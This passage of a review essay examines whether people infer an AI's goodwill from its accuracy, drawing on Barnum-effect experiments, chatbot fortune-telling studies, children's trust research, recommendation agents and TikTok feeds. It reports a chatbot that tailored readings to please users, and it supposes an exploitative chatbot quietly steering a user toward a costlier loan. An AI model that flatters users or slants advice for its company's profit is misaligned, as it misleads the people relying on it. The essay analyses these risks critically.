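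People may also defer to a description they disagree with. Springer and colleagues recount an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Its users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they thought them wrong, and one reasoned, "that's who the system says I am". Deferring to KnowMe was less absurd than deferring to the meter, because KnowMe had some real information, but its users were still treating it as an authority on a subject they knew better.

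Explaining how the system works doesn't necessarily help. In a later experiment, described in *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, the meter used a working model of mood, and some users could see which of their words had raised or lowered the score. Seeing this made the meter seem more accurate when it was very wrong. It made the meter seem less accurate when it was right, perhaps because users noticed how crudely it scored individual words.

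### Invented predictions about investing

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment that varied the supposed source of the predictions. Their 238 participants answered questions about astrology and personality, then played a simulated investment game. Afterwards they read predictions about their future investing, which supposedly came from an AI analysis of their play, from astrology and from personality psychology. The researchers had invented all the predictions, giving half the participants favourable ones and the other half unfavourable ones.

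The participants rated how valid each prediction seemed on a seven-point scale. These are the statistical model's estimates for its reference group, women with a bachelor's degree:

| Prediction | Estimated validity out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Favourable, from AI | 5.10 |
| Favourable, from personality psychology | 5.17 |
| Favourable, from astrology | 4.44 |
| Unfavourable, from AI | 3.91 |

Participants rated predictions labelled as AI 0.66 points more valid than those labelled as astrology, but not significantly more valid than those labelled as personality-based (a difference of 0.07). They rated favourable predictions 1.19 points more valid than unfavourable ones, so a favourable horoscope seemed more valid than an unfavourable AI prediction, which scored just below the middle of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis (Lee, 2024), reports that favourable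 predictions also seemed more personalised, reliable and useful.

People rated the favourable AI predictions as more personalised (about 5.3) than reliable (about 4.2). A prediction can apparently feel personal even to people who doubt its reliability.

Lee and colleagues expected analytical thinkers to find the AI more credible than astrology. They measured thinking style with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and with questions about how much people enjoy thinking, but found no evidence that it affected belief in any of the predictions. More analytical people rated the AI predictions as slightly more valid, but the difference could have been chance. Attitudes mattered more, with the estimated validity rating of an AI prediction rising by about one and a half points between the lowest and highest scores in the sample for either paranormal belief or liking AI.

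People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of "rational superstition". Part of the link may exist simply because some people give high ratings to everything.

The participants had some reason to believe the predictions. They had just played a game that could have revealed how they invest, the researchers had told them that an AI had analysed it, and they had no way to check predictions about the future. The experiment shows that people can believe a system knows them when it has no information about them, especially if its predictions are favourable, but it doesn't establish that they will believe anything labelled as AI. As in most of the Barnum experiments, nobody had to act on what they read or judge whether its source wished them well.

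### Fortune-telling with real chatbots

Both experiments used pretend AI. Many people now consult real chatbots about their future, particularly in China, where DeepSeek became popular for this in early 2025. Lin and colleagues read 1,045 social media posts about the practice. About 61% were positive, but only 28% expressed trust in the predictions, while 36% were sceptical and 6% expressed outright distrust. Many people enjoy the readings without fully believing them.

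Li and colleagues found more belief than Lin and colleagues did, in 232 posts and 23,340 comments on the platform Xiaohongshu. About 43% leaned towards believing DeepSeek's readings, 18% leaned towards disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. A language model did most of the sorting, and its agreement with human coders was only moderate to substantial. The two studies also used different categories, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

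We can't learn much about the general public from either set. People who think fortune-telling is nonsense seldom join these discussions, and Li and colleagues point out that users are more eager to post about a striking success than a dull failure. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they will pass an exam, and the chatbot is right about 500 of them by luck. If 20% of those with a correct prediction post about it, but only 5% of the others do, there will be 100 posts about successes and 25 about failures, and a newcomer reading them would see a success rate of 80% instead of 50%.

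Some users test the chatbot by asking the same question in separate conversations, and complain when the answers differ ("three tries, three different answers"). Such inconsistency is a good reason to doubt the answers. Other users compare several chatbots and take agreement as a sign of accuracy, but this is weak evidence because the models have probably learned from many of the same texts about Bazi and could all repeat the same errors.

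Repeating a question can also defeat the purpose of a test. In *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 regular users, followed online discussions for three weeks, and saw people repeat a question until the answer matched their expectations. If each answer has a 50% chance of being the one a user wants, four attempts will produce it at least once about 94% of the time. The AI doesn't have to work out what these users want to hear, as a cold reader would, because they keep asking until they get it.

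In a trial session, 17 of the 20 people Lin and colleagues interviewed noticed that the chatbot adapted its answers to their tone and expectations to please them, for instance by adding a hopeful note to every difficulty it described. Two expected this or were happy to accept it, because it gave them confidence. Two others wanted a neutral tone, which they said would make the readings more credible.

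Some participants knew this and still acted on the advice. One who was thinking of leaving a job stayed after the chatbot advised against quitting in 2025. Others suspended investments or postponed competitions. Lin and colleagues describe these as changes of timing that mostly reinforced what people were already inclined to do. Still, staying in a job for another year is a substantial decision. With only 20 interviews and no comparison group, nobody can tell what these people would have done without the advice.

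### Picking your own profile

Asking people whether a description fits them measures only felt accuracy. A better test is whether they can tell their own description from those of strangers:

1. The same chatbot writes a profile of every participant, following the same instructions and keeping to the same length.
2. The researchers remove names, jobs, places and anything else that would give a person away.
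3. Each participant receives five profiles in random order: their own and those of four strangers of similar age and background.
4. They rate the accuracy of each profile, then pick the one they think is theirs.

Someone who guesses will be right one time in five. Among 40 participants, guessing would produce 8 correct picks on average, and 13 or more only about 4% of the time. Thirteen correct picks would therefore be reasonable evidence that the profiles contain something specific to the people they describe, though the other 27 participants would have picked a stranger's profile.

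The ratings show how much of a profile's apparent accuracy depends on that specific content. If people rate their own profiles 6 out of 7 on average and strangers' profiles 5.5, a description of someone else would have impressed them nearly as much.

Hyman describes a study by Norman Sundberg (1955), who gave 44 students a well-established personality test. Two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each student from the results, and each student then had to choose between their own sketch and a fake one designed to suit almost anyone. Only 18 students chose their own, when guessing would have produced about 22 correct choices. The difference could be chance, but the result gives no sign that the students could recognise the psychologists' descriptions of them.

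The fake sketches were also very flattering. Men, for example, read that people naturally liked them. Sundberg's students may have chosen the nicer description instead of the truer one. Using strangers' profiles from the same chatbot avoids this problem, because all the profiles should be about equally flattering.

Language models can also act as the judges. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) had models write life stories based on real people's personality scores. After the researchers removed biographical details, other models matched the stories to the right personality profiles 79% of the time. How impressive that is depends on the number of profiles to choose from, since guessing is right half the time with two and a tenth of the time with ten. The matching test measured whether the stories preserved personality information, not whether people would recognise themselves in them.

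The matching test also has limits. A person might pick the right profile because of one trivial clue, such as a favourite phrase, even though the rest of it is wrong. They might also reject a profile that is right about something they don't know or won't admit. Researchers need an outside standard to check such a profile, such as the person's later behaviour. Predictions like those about investing also need an outside standard, so someone has to write them down in advance and compare them with what happens.

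The woman with the chatbot could try the test by exchanging anonymous profiles with four strangers. Suppose she is 50% sure that her profile contains something specific to her. Suppose also that she would certainly recognise the profile if it did, and would have a one in five chance of picking it if it didn't. A correct pick then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and should raise her confidence from 50% to 83%. She can't raise it further by repeating the test with the same profile, because she now knows which one is hers.

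## From being right to seeming kind

If the woman can pick out her own profile from those of four strangers, she has good reason to think the chatbot knows something about her. Concluding that it means well is a further step. Psychologists have mostly studied that step in how people judge other people. Many of their participants have been young children, who will answer a direct question about whether someone is nice.

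### The halo effect

Because of the halo effect, a manager who finds an employee clever may also rate the employee as honest, without having seen any sign of honesty. If clever employees were more honest on average, the manager could reasonably expect slightly more honesty from this one. The halo effect is any increase in the rating beyond that.

Research on how people judge one another often sorts their impressions into warmth and competence. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick trace both to what social animals have to work out when they meet, first whether the other animal intends good or ill and then whether it can act on that intention. Warmth is the closest match for benevolence, though people can also seem warm by being friendly.

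In-Mind's *Social Judgment* reports that when people judge an individual as warm, they tend to judge that person as competent too. The woman with the loan infers warmth from competence instead. To test whether people do this, researchers have to vary how accurate someone is and then ask how kind that person seems.

### What children infer from accuracy

Brosseau-Liard and Birch (2010) tested whether preschoolers infer kindness from accuracy. The children saw two people name things on four occasions, one correctly and the other incorrectly. They then answered questions about which of the two behaved kindly, such as "Who always shares her toys?" Ronfard and Lane report in *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* that five-year-olds judged the accurate person to be kinder, but four-year-olds did not.

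Knowing the right word for something has little to do with sharing toys, so this looks like a halo effect. Brosseau-Liard's 2008 thesis, *Preschool children's interpretation of others' history of accuracy*, reports the same pattern and suggests why it appears at five. Children of both ages took accuracy as a sign of knowledge, but the older ones treated it as a more stable trait and also expected the accurate person to know more about related subjects. The halo effect may therefore develop as children learn to think of people as having lasting traits.

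Four-year-olds do generalise in smaller ways. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) describe an experiment in which children met one person who knew which objects would make a machine go and another who didn't. The children expected the first person to know the name of an unfamiliar object. That is sensible, since someone who knows how objects work may well know what they are called. In other research, preschoolers made a less reasonable guess and expected physically stronger people to be more accurate.

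The question about toys forced children to choose between two people, so a child who thought the inaccurate person was mean, and had no opinion of the other, would still have picked the accurate one. Ronfard and Lane (2016), in *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, avoided this problem by using one person. They showed 120 children aged four to seven videos in which a woman called Tracy looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. She was right three times and wrong once. At the start, just after her error, and at the end, the children rated how nice and how smart she was.

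After Tracy gave one wrong answer about a sticker, children rated her as less nice as well as less smart, and the drop was larger among older children. Both ratings had recovered by the end, but her correct answers didn't make her seem any nicer than she had at the start. This may be because the children already thought well of her, leaving little room for improvement. Still, the experiment gives better evidence that errors can damage a reputation for kindness than that accuracy can create one.

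How nice Tracy seemed also had little to do with whether children followed her advice. After her error, they were more likely to choose the cup she named if she had been right in earlier rounds, but how nice they rated her made no significant difference. In the last round, children trusted her more if they thought she was smarter, but not if they thought she was nicer.

In a study of 111 children, *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues* (Fobert, 2024) found that those aged five to eight thought a person who openly disagreed was less benevolent, but this didn't affect whom they chose to learn from.

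### When accuracy is a way of helping

In another experiment, children had to say outright whether someone was trying to help them. Ronfard, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *How children use accuracy information to infer informant intentions*, asked 80 children aged four to eight to find a sticker hidden in a dollhouse. Each child received a note, supposedly from a child who had played earlier and knew where the sticker was. Half the notes circled the wrong place, and these raised the average search time to about 37 seconds, from about 10 with the correct notes.

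Among the younger children, 90% of those with a correct note said the writer was trying to help, compared with 60% of those with a wrong note. Among the older children, the figures were 100% and 45%. When the older children with a wrong note had to choose a motive, 40% said the writer had made a mistake and only 25% said the writer wanted them to lose.

In a second experiment, with 124 children, some received a blank note and heard that the writer had to leave before finishing it. They found this note less helpful than a correct one. But they shared as many of their own stickers with the writer as children with a correct note did, while children with a wrong note shared fewer. The children seem to have been rewarding good intentions more than useful information.

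The children in the dollhouse game had a good reason to connect accuracy with goodwill. The writer knew where the sticker was, so circling the right place was a way of helping. Suppose a child is 50% sure that the writer wants her to win, and that a friendly writer would circle the right place 95% of the time and an unfriendly one 5% of the time. A correct note then has a likelihood ratio of 19 and should raise her confidence to 95%.

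The chatbot's remark about the woman's flat is different, because an exploitative system would have no reason to get it wrong. For her, the equivalent of the sticker is the cheapest loan, and she would have to compare loans to find out whether the chatbot had recommended it.

Relying on a well-informed person can be dangerous. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* describes a field experiment in which a stranger tried to get children aged three to six to leave with them. The accuracy of the stranger's information significantly affected whether children trusted the stranger, and most five- and six-year-olds refused to go if the information was wrong. This precaution helps against a careless stranger, but a stranger who had planned an abduction could find out accurate information in advance.

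Children deciding whom to trust may also give more weight to a person's record of accuracy than to their bad intentions, according to a 2013 study by Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman that Ronfard and colleagues cite.

### Errors that look deliberate

Adults' opinions of someone's competence and kindness don't always change together. In one experiment, Ronfard and Lane showed 66 children aged four to seven and 62 adults videos in which Tracy named the wrong cup six times in a row. The adults earned five cents for each sticker they found.

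The children came to see Tracy as a little less nice and a little less smart, and about half still thought she had named the wrong cup by mistake. The adults came to see her as less nice but smarter, and nearly all decided she had done it on purpose.

The adults' reaction makes sense. Someone guessing between two cups has a 1 in 64 chance of being wrong six times in a row, so Tracy probably knew where the sticker was. A player who always chose the other cup would have found all six stickers. The adults noticed that she was competent and took this as part of the evidence that she was unkind.

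Half of the participants heard Tracy apologise after each error. By the end, the apologies had made her seem less smart, but no nicer, than she seemed to the other half.

These adults could separate competence from kindness because Tracy misled them in every round and they saw the sticker after each one. A chatbot that slanted only its advice about loans would be much harder to catch.

### When competence looks cold

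Competence can also make someone seem less warm. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) found that when people compared two groups and one was clearly more competent, they tended to see that group as colder. Psychologists call this compensation, because people seem to make up for a low opinion of one quality with a higher opinion of the other.

In-Mind describes the same trade-off in stereotypes. People may think of homemakers as warm but incompetent and of feminists as competent but cold. In-Mind also reports that halos are typical when people judge individuals, while compensation is typical when they judge whole groups.

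Comparison doesn't always produce compensation. The five-year-olds who answered the question about toys were also comparing two people, and they thought the more accurate one was kinder. But they were judging individuals rather than groups, and they were much younger than the participants in most research on stereotypes.

If these patterns carry over to AI, someone comparing AI with humans might see AI as capable but cold, yet judge their own chatbot as an individual and see it as warmer because it is accurate. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite research in which people saw AI as lacking the capacity to truly feel or care, which fits the first part of this guess. The woman could believe this about AI in general and still feel that her own chatbot is on her side.

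### Feeling understood

People may also see someone as kind because they feel understood by them, without first considering that person's competence. The psychologist Harry Reis and his colleagues study perceived partner responsiveness, which is a person's belief that a partner understands them, values them and cares about their well-being. The partner may be more or less responsive than the person believes.

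Questionnaires on responsiveness typically combine answers about understanding and caring into one score. This works well for studying couples, in whom the two tend to go together, but it can hide the difference between feeling understood and feeling cared for. Suppose the woman gives her chatbot 7 out of 7 for understanding her, 5 for valuing her and 3 for caring about her, an average of 5. A friend who gives a different chatbot 5 on all three has the same average, although the friend believes much more strongly that the chatbot cares.

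Ohtsubo and colleagues' experiments with the coloured signal have this problem too, because their averages combine ratings of understanding and caring.

The psychoanalysts Peter Fonagy and Elizabeth Allison have a theory of how feeling understood makes people willing to learn. It starts with mentalizing, which means imagining the thoughts and feelings behind someone's behaviour. In a statement of the theory for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, they describe a caregiver who is interested in a child's mind. The child finds that the caregiver sees them accurately, as someone who thinks and feels, and this helps the child learn to understand other minds.

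The experience also creates what Fonagy and Allison call epistemic trust, which lets a person absorb and use the knowledge someone else offers. (Researchers who study children's trust in informants use the term more narrowly, to mean believing what someone says.) Fonagy and Allison think psychotherapy works in a similar way, in that a patient who feels understood by the therapist becomes more willing to learn from them.

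The theory could explain why the woman accepted advice about a loan from a chatbot that had named her fear, even if she never concluded that the chatbot was kind. Feeling recognised might have made her more open to its advice before she considered its motives. If so, warning her that accuracy is poor evidence of goodwill might not help much, because she never consciously used accuracy as evidence.

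But it is hard to tell from ordinary family life whether being understood is enough to produce this openness. A caregiver who knows what frightens a child has usually also fed, comforted and protected that child. Any of these could be why the child is willing to learn from the caregiver.

### A reasonable habit among people

Neither theory describes an obvious error. In partners and parents, understanding and care usually develop together, so it is reasonable to treat one as a sign of the other, but this reasoning doesn't extend to software.

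The habit can fail with people too, as when a manipulative person understands someone without caring about them. Even young children can notice the difference if it is obvious enough. *Selectivity in early prosocial behavior* describes an experiment with two puppets, one of which told three-year-olds the solution to a puzzle. The other said it knew the solution but wouldn't share it. The children were more likely to call the first puppet helpful, and more willing to help it in return.

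The children could tell that the second puppet was unhelpful because it openly refused, though they may have been reacting partly to the lack of information. An exploitative chatbot would have no reason to refuse openly. It could answer every question politely, and the woman would get no comparable warning.

### Feeling heard by AI

Experiments with AI have mostly measured whether people feel heard, which includes feeling understood, validated and valued. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, and the AI was also better at detecting the recipients' emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI.

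A follow-up study of the messages' content found that the AI was better at giving emotional support and holding back from practical suggestions. Such suggestions may do less to make someone feel heard. The AI's approach is fine for a person who wants sympathy, but the woman wanted help with a budget. A reply that made her feel heard might still leave out the most useful thing she could learn, such as the total cost of the loan.

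When people are told truthfully who wrote each reply, the AI loses its advantage but still does as well as humans. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when replies from both were accurately labeled. It also cites an experiment in which people benefited from talking about their emotions for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a human or an AI. So people who know they are using a chatbot, as most users do, can still feel heard by it.

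This paper also found that outside judges saw AI replies as more compassionate than replies from human experts. Compassion is closer to goodwill than understanding is. But these judges were reading replies meant for someone else, and they could find a reply compassionate without believing that its source would put anyone's interests first.

Other experiments have also found an effect of the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes one in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled some as human. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathetic, but they rated these replies lower the more they suspected that a human had used AI to edit them.

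The paper's main finding is that people preferred to receive empathy from a human even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. They may have wanted someone who cared as well as chose the right words. If so, many people who feel understood by an AI don't conclude that it cares about them, or don't believe it strongly enough to choose the AI over a person.

Labels can also affect how people judge advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. People who saw the "human" label rated the advice as slightly more empathic and reliable than people who saw the "AI" label did. If you picked one person from each of those two groups at random, the one who saw the "human" label would have given the higher empathy rating about 58% of the time, assuming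 the ratings follow bell curves. The figure for reliability is about the same.

Advice labeled as coming from a human working with AI scored about as low as advice labeled as coming from AI alone. The label didn't affect how easy people found the advice to understand, whereas a very broad halo effect would have lowered that rating too.

An AI label may give some protection against mistaking understanding for care, but these experiments don't show how long that protection lasts. The woman has known from the start that she is talking to software, but after a year of accurate remarks she may seldom think about it. Trials of chatbots that adapt to their users are closer to her situation than experiments with a single reply.

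### Which studies measured goodwill

Feeling heard, liking someone and following their advice are all different from believing that they want what is good for you. The studies vary in how closely they measured that belief:

| Study | What participants judged or did | Did it measure belief in goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| Brosseau-Liard and Birch | Which of two people behaves kindly | Yes, but towards people in general |
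| Ronfard and Lane, one error | Whether Tracy was nice, and whether she erred on purpose | Yes |
| Ronfard and Lane, six errors | The same | Yes |
| Ronfard and colleagues | Whether the writer of a note was trying to help them | Yes, most directly |
| Judd and colleagues | How warm a group seemed | Partly, since warmth includes friendliness |
| *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* | Whether to leave with a stranger | No, it measured reliance |
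| Yin and colleagues | How heard they felt | Partly, since this includes feeling valued |
| *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* | How empathic, reliable and clear some advice was | No, it measured impressions of the advice |

The studies that measured judgments of goodwill most directly used human informants who were right or wrong about objects, such as stickers. The AI experiments were closer to the woman's situation in other ways, but they measured how a reply came across. Ohtsubo and Tamada's experiment with self-introductions comes closest to combining the two, because the writers rated readers who remembered more about them as nicer and more helpful. But those readers were human, and the writers didn't have to rely on their advice.

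A more direct experiment could have a chatbot describe every participant in the same friendly tone, drawing on the participant's own past conversations for some and a stranger's for others. The researchers would then ask participants how well the chatbot understood them and whether it would recommend a worse loan that earned its company more. If accurate descriptions improved only the answers to the first question, participants would be crediting the chatbot with insight but not goodwill. The researchers could also offer everyone the same loan and record who compared it with others before accepting, since an accurate description might lead people to check less even if they didn't think the chatbot was kind.

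## Recommender systems that seem to know their users

Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked shoppers whether recommendation agents have their interests at heart. These agents are programs that find out what a customer wants, often by asking questions, and suggest products to match. An agent on a shop's website might serve the shop's interests, so the researchers measured belief in its benevolence separately from belief in its competence.

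### Goodwill in a camera adviser

Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that people see benevolence and integrity in these agents. According to an earlier conference paper, *Trust and TAM for Online Recommendation Agents* (Wang and Benbasat, 2004), they recruited 120 students who didn't own a digital camera and had them choose one for a friend and another for a relative. An agent asked each student about their needs and recommended cameras. Afterwards, the students rated statements about the agent from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

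| Belief | One of the statements | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It has good knowledge about digital cameras | 5.55 |
| Benevolence | It puts my interest first | 6.18 |
| Integrity | It is honest | 6.04 |

The students rated the agent higher for benevolence than for competence. The average benevolence rating was only about a point above the middle of the scale, but if the ratings followed a bell curve, about 82% of students leaned toward agreeing that the agent was benevolent. They had used it for two imaginary purchases and had never seen what it would do if a shop could profit from worse advice.

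Students who thought the agent more competent also tended to think it more benevolent (a correlation of 0.65). Of two students picked at random, the one who rated the agent higher for competence would also rate it higher for benevolence about 73% of the time. Students may have inferred goodwill from competence, but some of the correlation probably comes from the questionnaire. One statement about competence was that the agent is able to understand the student's needs, and one about benevolence was that it wants to. A student who felt understood would probably agree with both. A salesperson on commission also wants to understand a customer's needs, so agreeing with the second statement needn't mean much about goodwill.

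Wang and Benbasat also acknowledge that they measured everything at the same time with the same questionnaire. Someone in a generous mood would have given higher ratings throughout.

### Personalisation and emotional trust

*The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) looked at whether people trust an agent more when it seems personalised to them. It distinguished cognitive trust, meaning beliefs about the agent, from emotional trust, roughly how comfortable someone feels relying on it. People tried two commercial agents. Those who saw an agent as more personalised trusted it more in both ways and were more willing to adopt it.

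Customers could use an agent as an aid to their own decision or delegate the decision to it. Cognitive trust, the belief that an agent was reliable, was linked to delegation only through emotional trust, the feeling of being comfortable with it. Cognitive trust was linked to using the agent as an aid both directly and through emotional trust. The woman who took the loan without looking at others was close to delegating, so on this account her feelings about the chatbot mattered more than her beliefs about it.

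The study is weaker evidence about cause and effect than the word "experiment" suggests. People may see an agent as personalised partly because they already trust it. Komiak and Benbasat analysed the answers with a statistical method that estimates the strength of each arrow in a diagram the researchers have drawn in advance. The method can show that the answers fit the diagram, but they might fit almost as well with an arrow reversed. Comparing two commercial agents doesn't establish that personalisation causes trust, because such products also differ in other ways.

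A stronger test would use a single agent and give some customers, chosen at random, recommendations based on a stranger's answers. If those customers trusted the agent less than the others did, the poor match would have to be the cause. Komiak and Benbasat's results show that a sense of personalisation is correlated with trust, and are consistent with personalisation causing trust.

Komiak's thesis, *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption*, includes recordings of 49 people thinking aloud for about 40 minutes each as they used an agent. They formed trust or distrust in the same way whether the agent represented their needs well or badly. The number of thoughts related to trust fell by almost half between the first use and the second, then levelled off. Familiarity also had little total effect on adoption, and Komiak concluded that customers mostly decide during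 their first session. If chatbots are similar, the woman may have made up her mind about hers long before the year was over, though a few laboratory sessions are weak evidence about a year of conversations.

### What makes an agent seem to mean well

In *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (2007), Wang and Benbasat tested whether explanations can increase users' trust in a recommendation agent. They built an agent that offered three types of explanation and found that each type affected different beliefs about the agent.

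| Type of explanation | What it might tell a camera buyer | Beliefs it strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| How | How the agent got from your answers to this camera | Competence and benevolence |
| Why | Why the agent is asking about your budget | Benevolence |
| Trade-off | What you give up to get a longer zoom | Integrity |

Someone who explains why they are asking a question understandably seems considerate, but an exploitative agent could give the same explanation. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it is asking about her budget to avoid showing her cameras she can't afford. That could be true even if the agent then picks the camera within her budget that earns the highest commission.

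Nearly a decade later, *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (Wang and Benbasat, 2016) compared the effects of an agent's performance and its transparency. It measured performance by how good the advice seemed, how much effort the agent took to use and how far it restricted the customer's choices. All three measures affected belief in the agent's competence, but none affected belief in its benevolence or integrity. Transparency, meaning how well people thought they could see what the agent was doing, affected belief in all three qualities.

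Customers who thought the advice was good credited the agent with skill but not with goodwill, which directly challenges the idea that people infer goodwill from accuracy. The earlier correlation of 0.65 doesn't contradict this, since it could come from the overlapping statements or from differences in how transparent the agent seemed. However, good advice about cameras is different from an accurate description of the customer, and a customer who gets a suitable camera may feel well served without feeling that the agent knows them.

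The agents in these experiments asked customers what they wanted, but many newer ones infer it from data. *The Impact of Trust and Recommendation Quality* (Ebrahimi, Ghasemaghaei and Benbasat, 2022) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies of both types. Better recommendations strongly improved what people thought of agents that asked questions. With agents that inferred preferences, better recommendations had no significant effect on what people thought of the agent and mainly improved how they felt about it.

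One possible reason is that customers who have answered questions can see where a good recommendation came from. Customers who weren't asked anything have less to reason about and may simply be pleased. Inference could therefore be better than questioning at producing the comfortable feeling that goes with delegation. But the same meta-analysis found that feelings mattered less than thoughts for whether people adopted the agents that infer, and more for the agents that ask. A pleasant surprise may therefore do little to get people to adopt an agent that infers unless they also think it is useful.

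### Feeds that seem to send messages

Social media companies rarely ask users what they want to see. TikTok opens on its For You page, a stream of videos mostly from accounts the user doesn't follow. The software infers what to show from behaviour such as likes, comments and especially watch time. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) describe how users see their own changing identities reflected in this feed.

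Some users even take a recommended video as a kind of cosmic intervention. In *In FYP We Trust*, Cotter, DeCook and colleagues (2022) coined the term "algorithmic conspirituality" for this experience, combining "conspiracy" and "spirituality". Many of the videos encourage this interpretation with the message that whoever sees the video was meant to see it.

In one example, a woman tells viewers that they asked her to bring them a reminder when they needed it. She says they are going through a transition and have many dormant talents. One viewer commented that the timing was "immaculate", because she had stopped working a month earlier and was worried about money. The message is made up of Barnum statements, and the one about dormant talents resembles a line in Forer's 1949 sketch, which told students that they had a lot of unused ability.

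The feed adds timing to the Barnum effect. Suppose the software shows the video to 100,000 people at random, and one in 50 of them has recently left a job. The timing will seem perfect to 2,000 people, even though the software knew nothing about any of them. Those who find the video irrelevant will scroll past without writing a comment. (TikTok does not choose at random, so some of the good timing is probably real.)

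Cotter and colleagues chose three videos from their own feeds to illustrate the idea, so their paper doesn't show how common it is. They also suggest that some believers may think the algorithm has mystical powers, while others may just overestimate what it can work out from data.

A later study by Cotter, Ritchart and colleagues (2024), *If you're reading this, it's meant for you*, used interviews and focus groups with 25 TikTok users. Many could explain the feed as technology and still feel that a particular video was a sign. In Penn State News' *Q&A* about the research, Cotter says everyone the team interviewed understood to some degree that the feed was a computational process. People leaned towards a divine explanation when a video matched their situation extraordinarily well, when they were already emotional, or when they had spiritual beliefs to draw on. Most did not want to believe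 it, and one called the idea "goofy", but some described moments when a well-timed video had given them hope.

Some of these users saw the algorithm as a channel for a higher power, and others didn't clearly separate the two, so they were not necessarily crediting TikTok with goodwill. Annenberg School for Communication's *How #ChristianTikTok Users Understand and Utilize the Platform's Algorithm* describes a user who claimed that God had told him, "I am your algorithm". Someone who believes this is inferring benevolence from accuracy, but attributes the benevolence to God. The practical risk is similar, because a viewer who trusts the sender of a message has less reason to ask why a company's software selected it.

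Other people can take advantage of this belief. In *Algorithmic conspirituality*, Kanthawala, Cotter and colleagues analysed TikTok videos and identified five aspects of the belief. One is "injunctive", meaning that the video tells the viewer what to do. Cotter argues that the format makes content more persuasive by suggesting to viewers that others share their thoughts and approve of them. The 2022 paper includes a sponsored post that used the same approach to promote a prize draw by the retailers Sephora and Kohl's. None of this research measured whether people bought or did anything they otherwise wouldn't have.

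A user's belief that an algorithm knows them can also improve their experience of it. Cotter and colleagues cite research on online dating in which people who trusted the matching algorithm had better first dates, though not because the algorithm chose better partners. These users would see a good date as further evidence that the algorithm's model of them was accurate.

### When accuracy is unsettling

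Other people find accuracy alarming. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), the psychologist Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues showed people profiles of their personality and values based on their social media posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the 18 volunteers came from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area, and all but one agreed that the profile had captured their personality. The volunteers found the profiles "creepily accurate" and disliked the idea of sharing them in many situations.

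The volunteers had no stranger's profile to compare with their own, so some of this accuracy may have been the Barnum effect. The Good Times reporter tried the same algorithm and learned that she was consistent and enjoyed familiar routines, which is true of many people.

Despite their misgivings, most volunteers said they would share their KnowMe profiles in imaginary scenarios. Thirteen out of 14 would do so in return for recommendations of local events, and 10 out of 17 would do so in a job application. Some feared that refusing would look like hiding something. Others thought companies would use their data whatever they decided. The volunteers also felt unqualified to make significant changes to their profiles because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. They deferred to it even while finding it creepy, and an overseer who feels uneasy about a system could do the same.

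In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson invited people to try a new social media platform for at least five minutes, without mentioning that the other users were bots or that an AI might profile them. Afterwards, they explained what a language model could infer from a person's activity and offered to produce a report. Of 262 participants, 218 accepted. The model's inferences matched the information participants had already given the recruitment service 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age group.

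When the model was right, some people wrote that they were "impressed" or "intrigued", and others that they were "freaked out". Some were glad that it had profiled them correctly, and several were happy when it underestimated their age. About 57% of participants expected to think more carefully about what they did online. The study was meant to raise awareness of profiling, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, seeing how accurate the model could be seems to have made many of them more guarded.

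In *Putting trust to the test*, Schellewald (2025) followed 30 young adults in the United Kingdom for a year as they used TikTok. Videos that were too general or too specific strained their trust. Jade, a student who used the app every day, sometimes saw videos that felt "too close to home", and she covered her phone's camera. Rhea had used TikTok for well over two years and still felt as though there was a spy in her phone.

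Both kept using it. Another participant, Joyce, thought many criticisms of TikTok were probably correct, but she ignored them because she was having too much fun. Schellewald argues that people put such worries aside because they can't enjoy entertainment while constantly questioning it, and because they have little control over the alternatives. Continuing to use a system is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks it means well.

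In experiments reported in the 2019 article *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John found that people consider targeted advertising less acceptable when it uses information from outside the website they are on, or information that a company has inferred instead of being told. Revealing either practice made advertisements less effective. Advertisements became more effective when a website that people trusted revealed that it had used information in ways they found acceptable. The experiments did not measure belief in anyone's goodwill, but they show that people can react badly to a well-targeted message once they learn how a company chose it for them.

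### What decides between warmth and unease

Consent seems to matter, but it isn't enough to prevent unease. Warshaw's volunteers had agreed to the analysis and still found it creepy. In Yu and colleagues' study, 44 of the 262 participants declined a report, so the study probably missed the reactions of some of the people who would have disliked it most. Companies that profile people without asking would presumably get a worse reaction than either study did.

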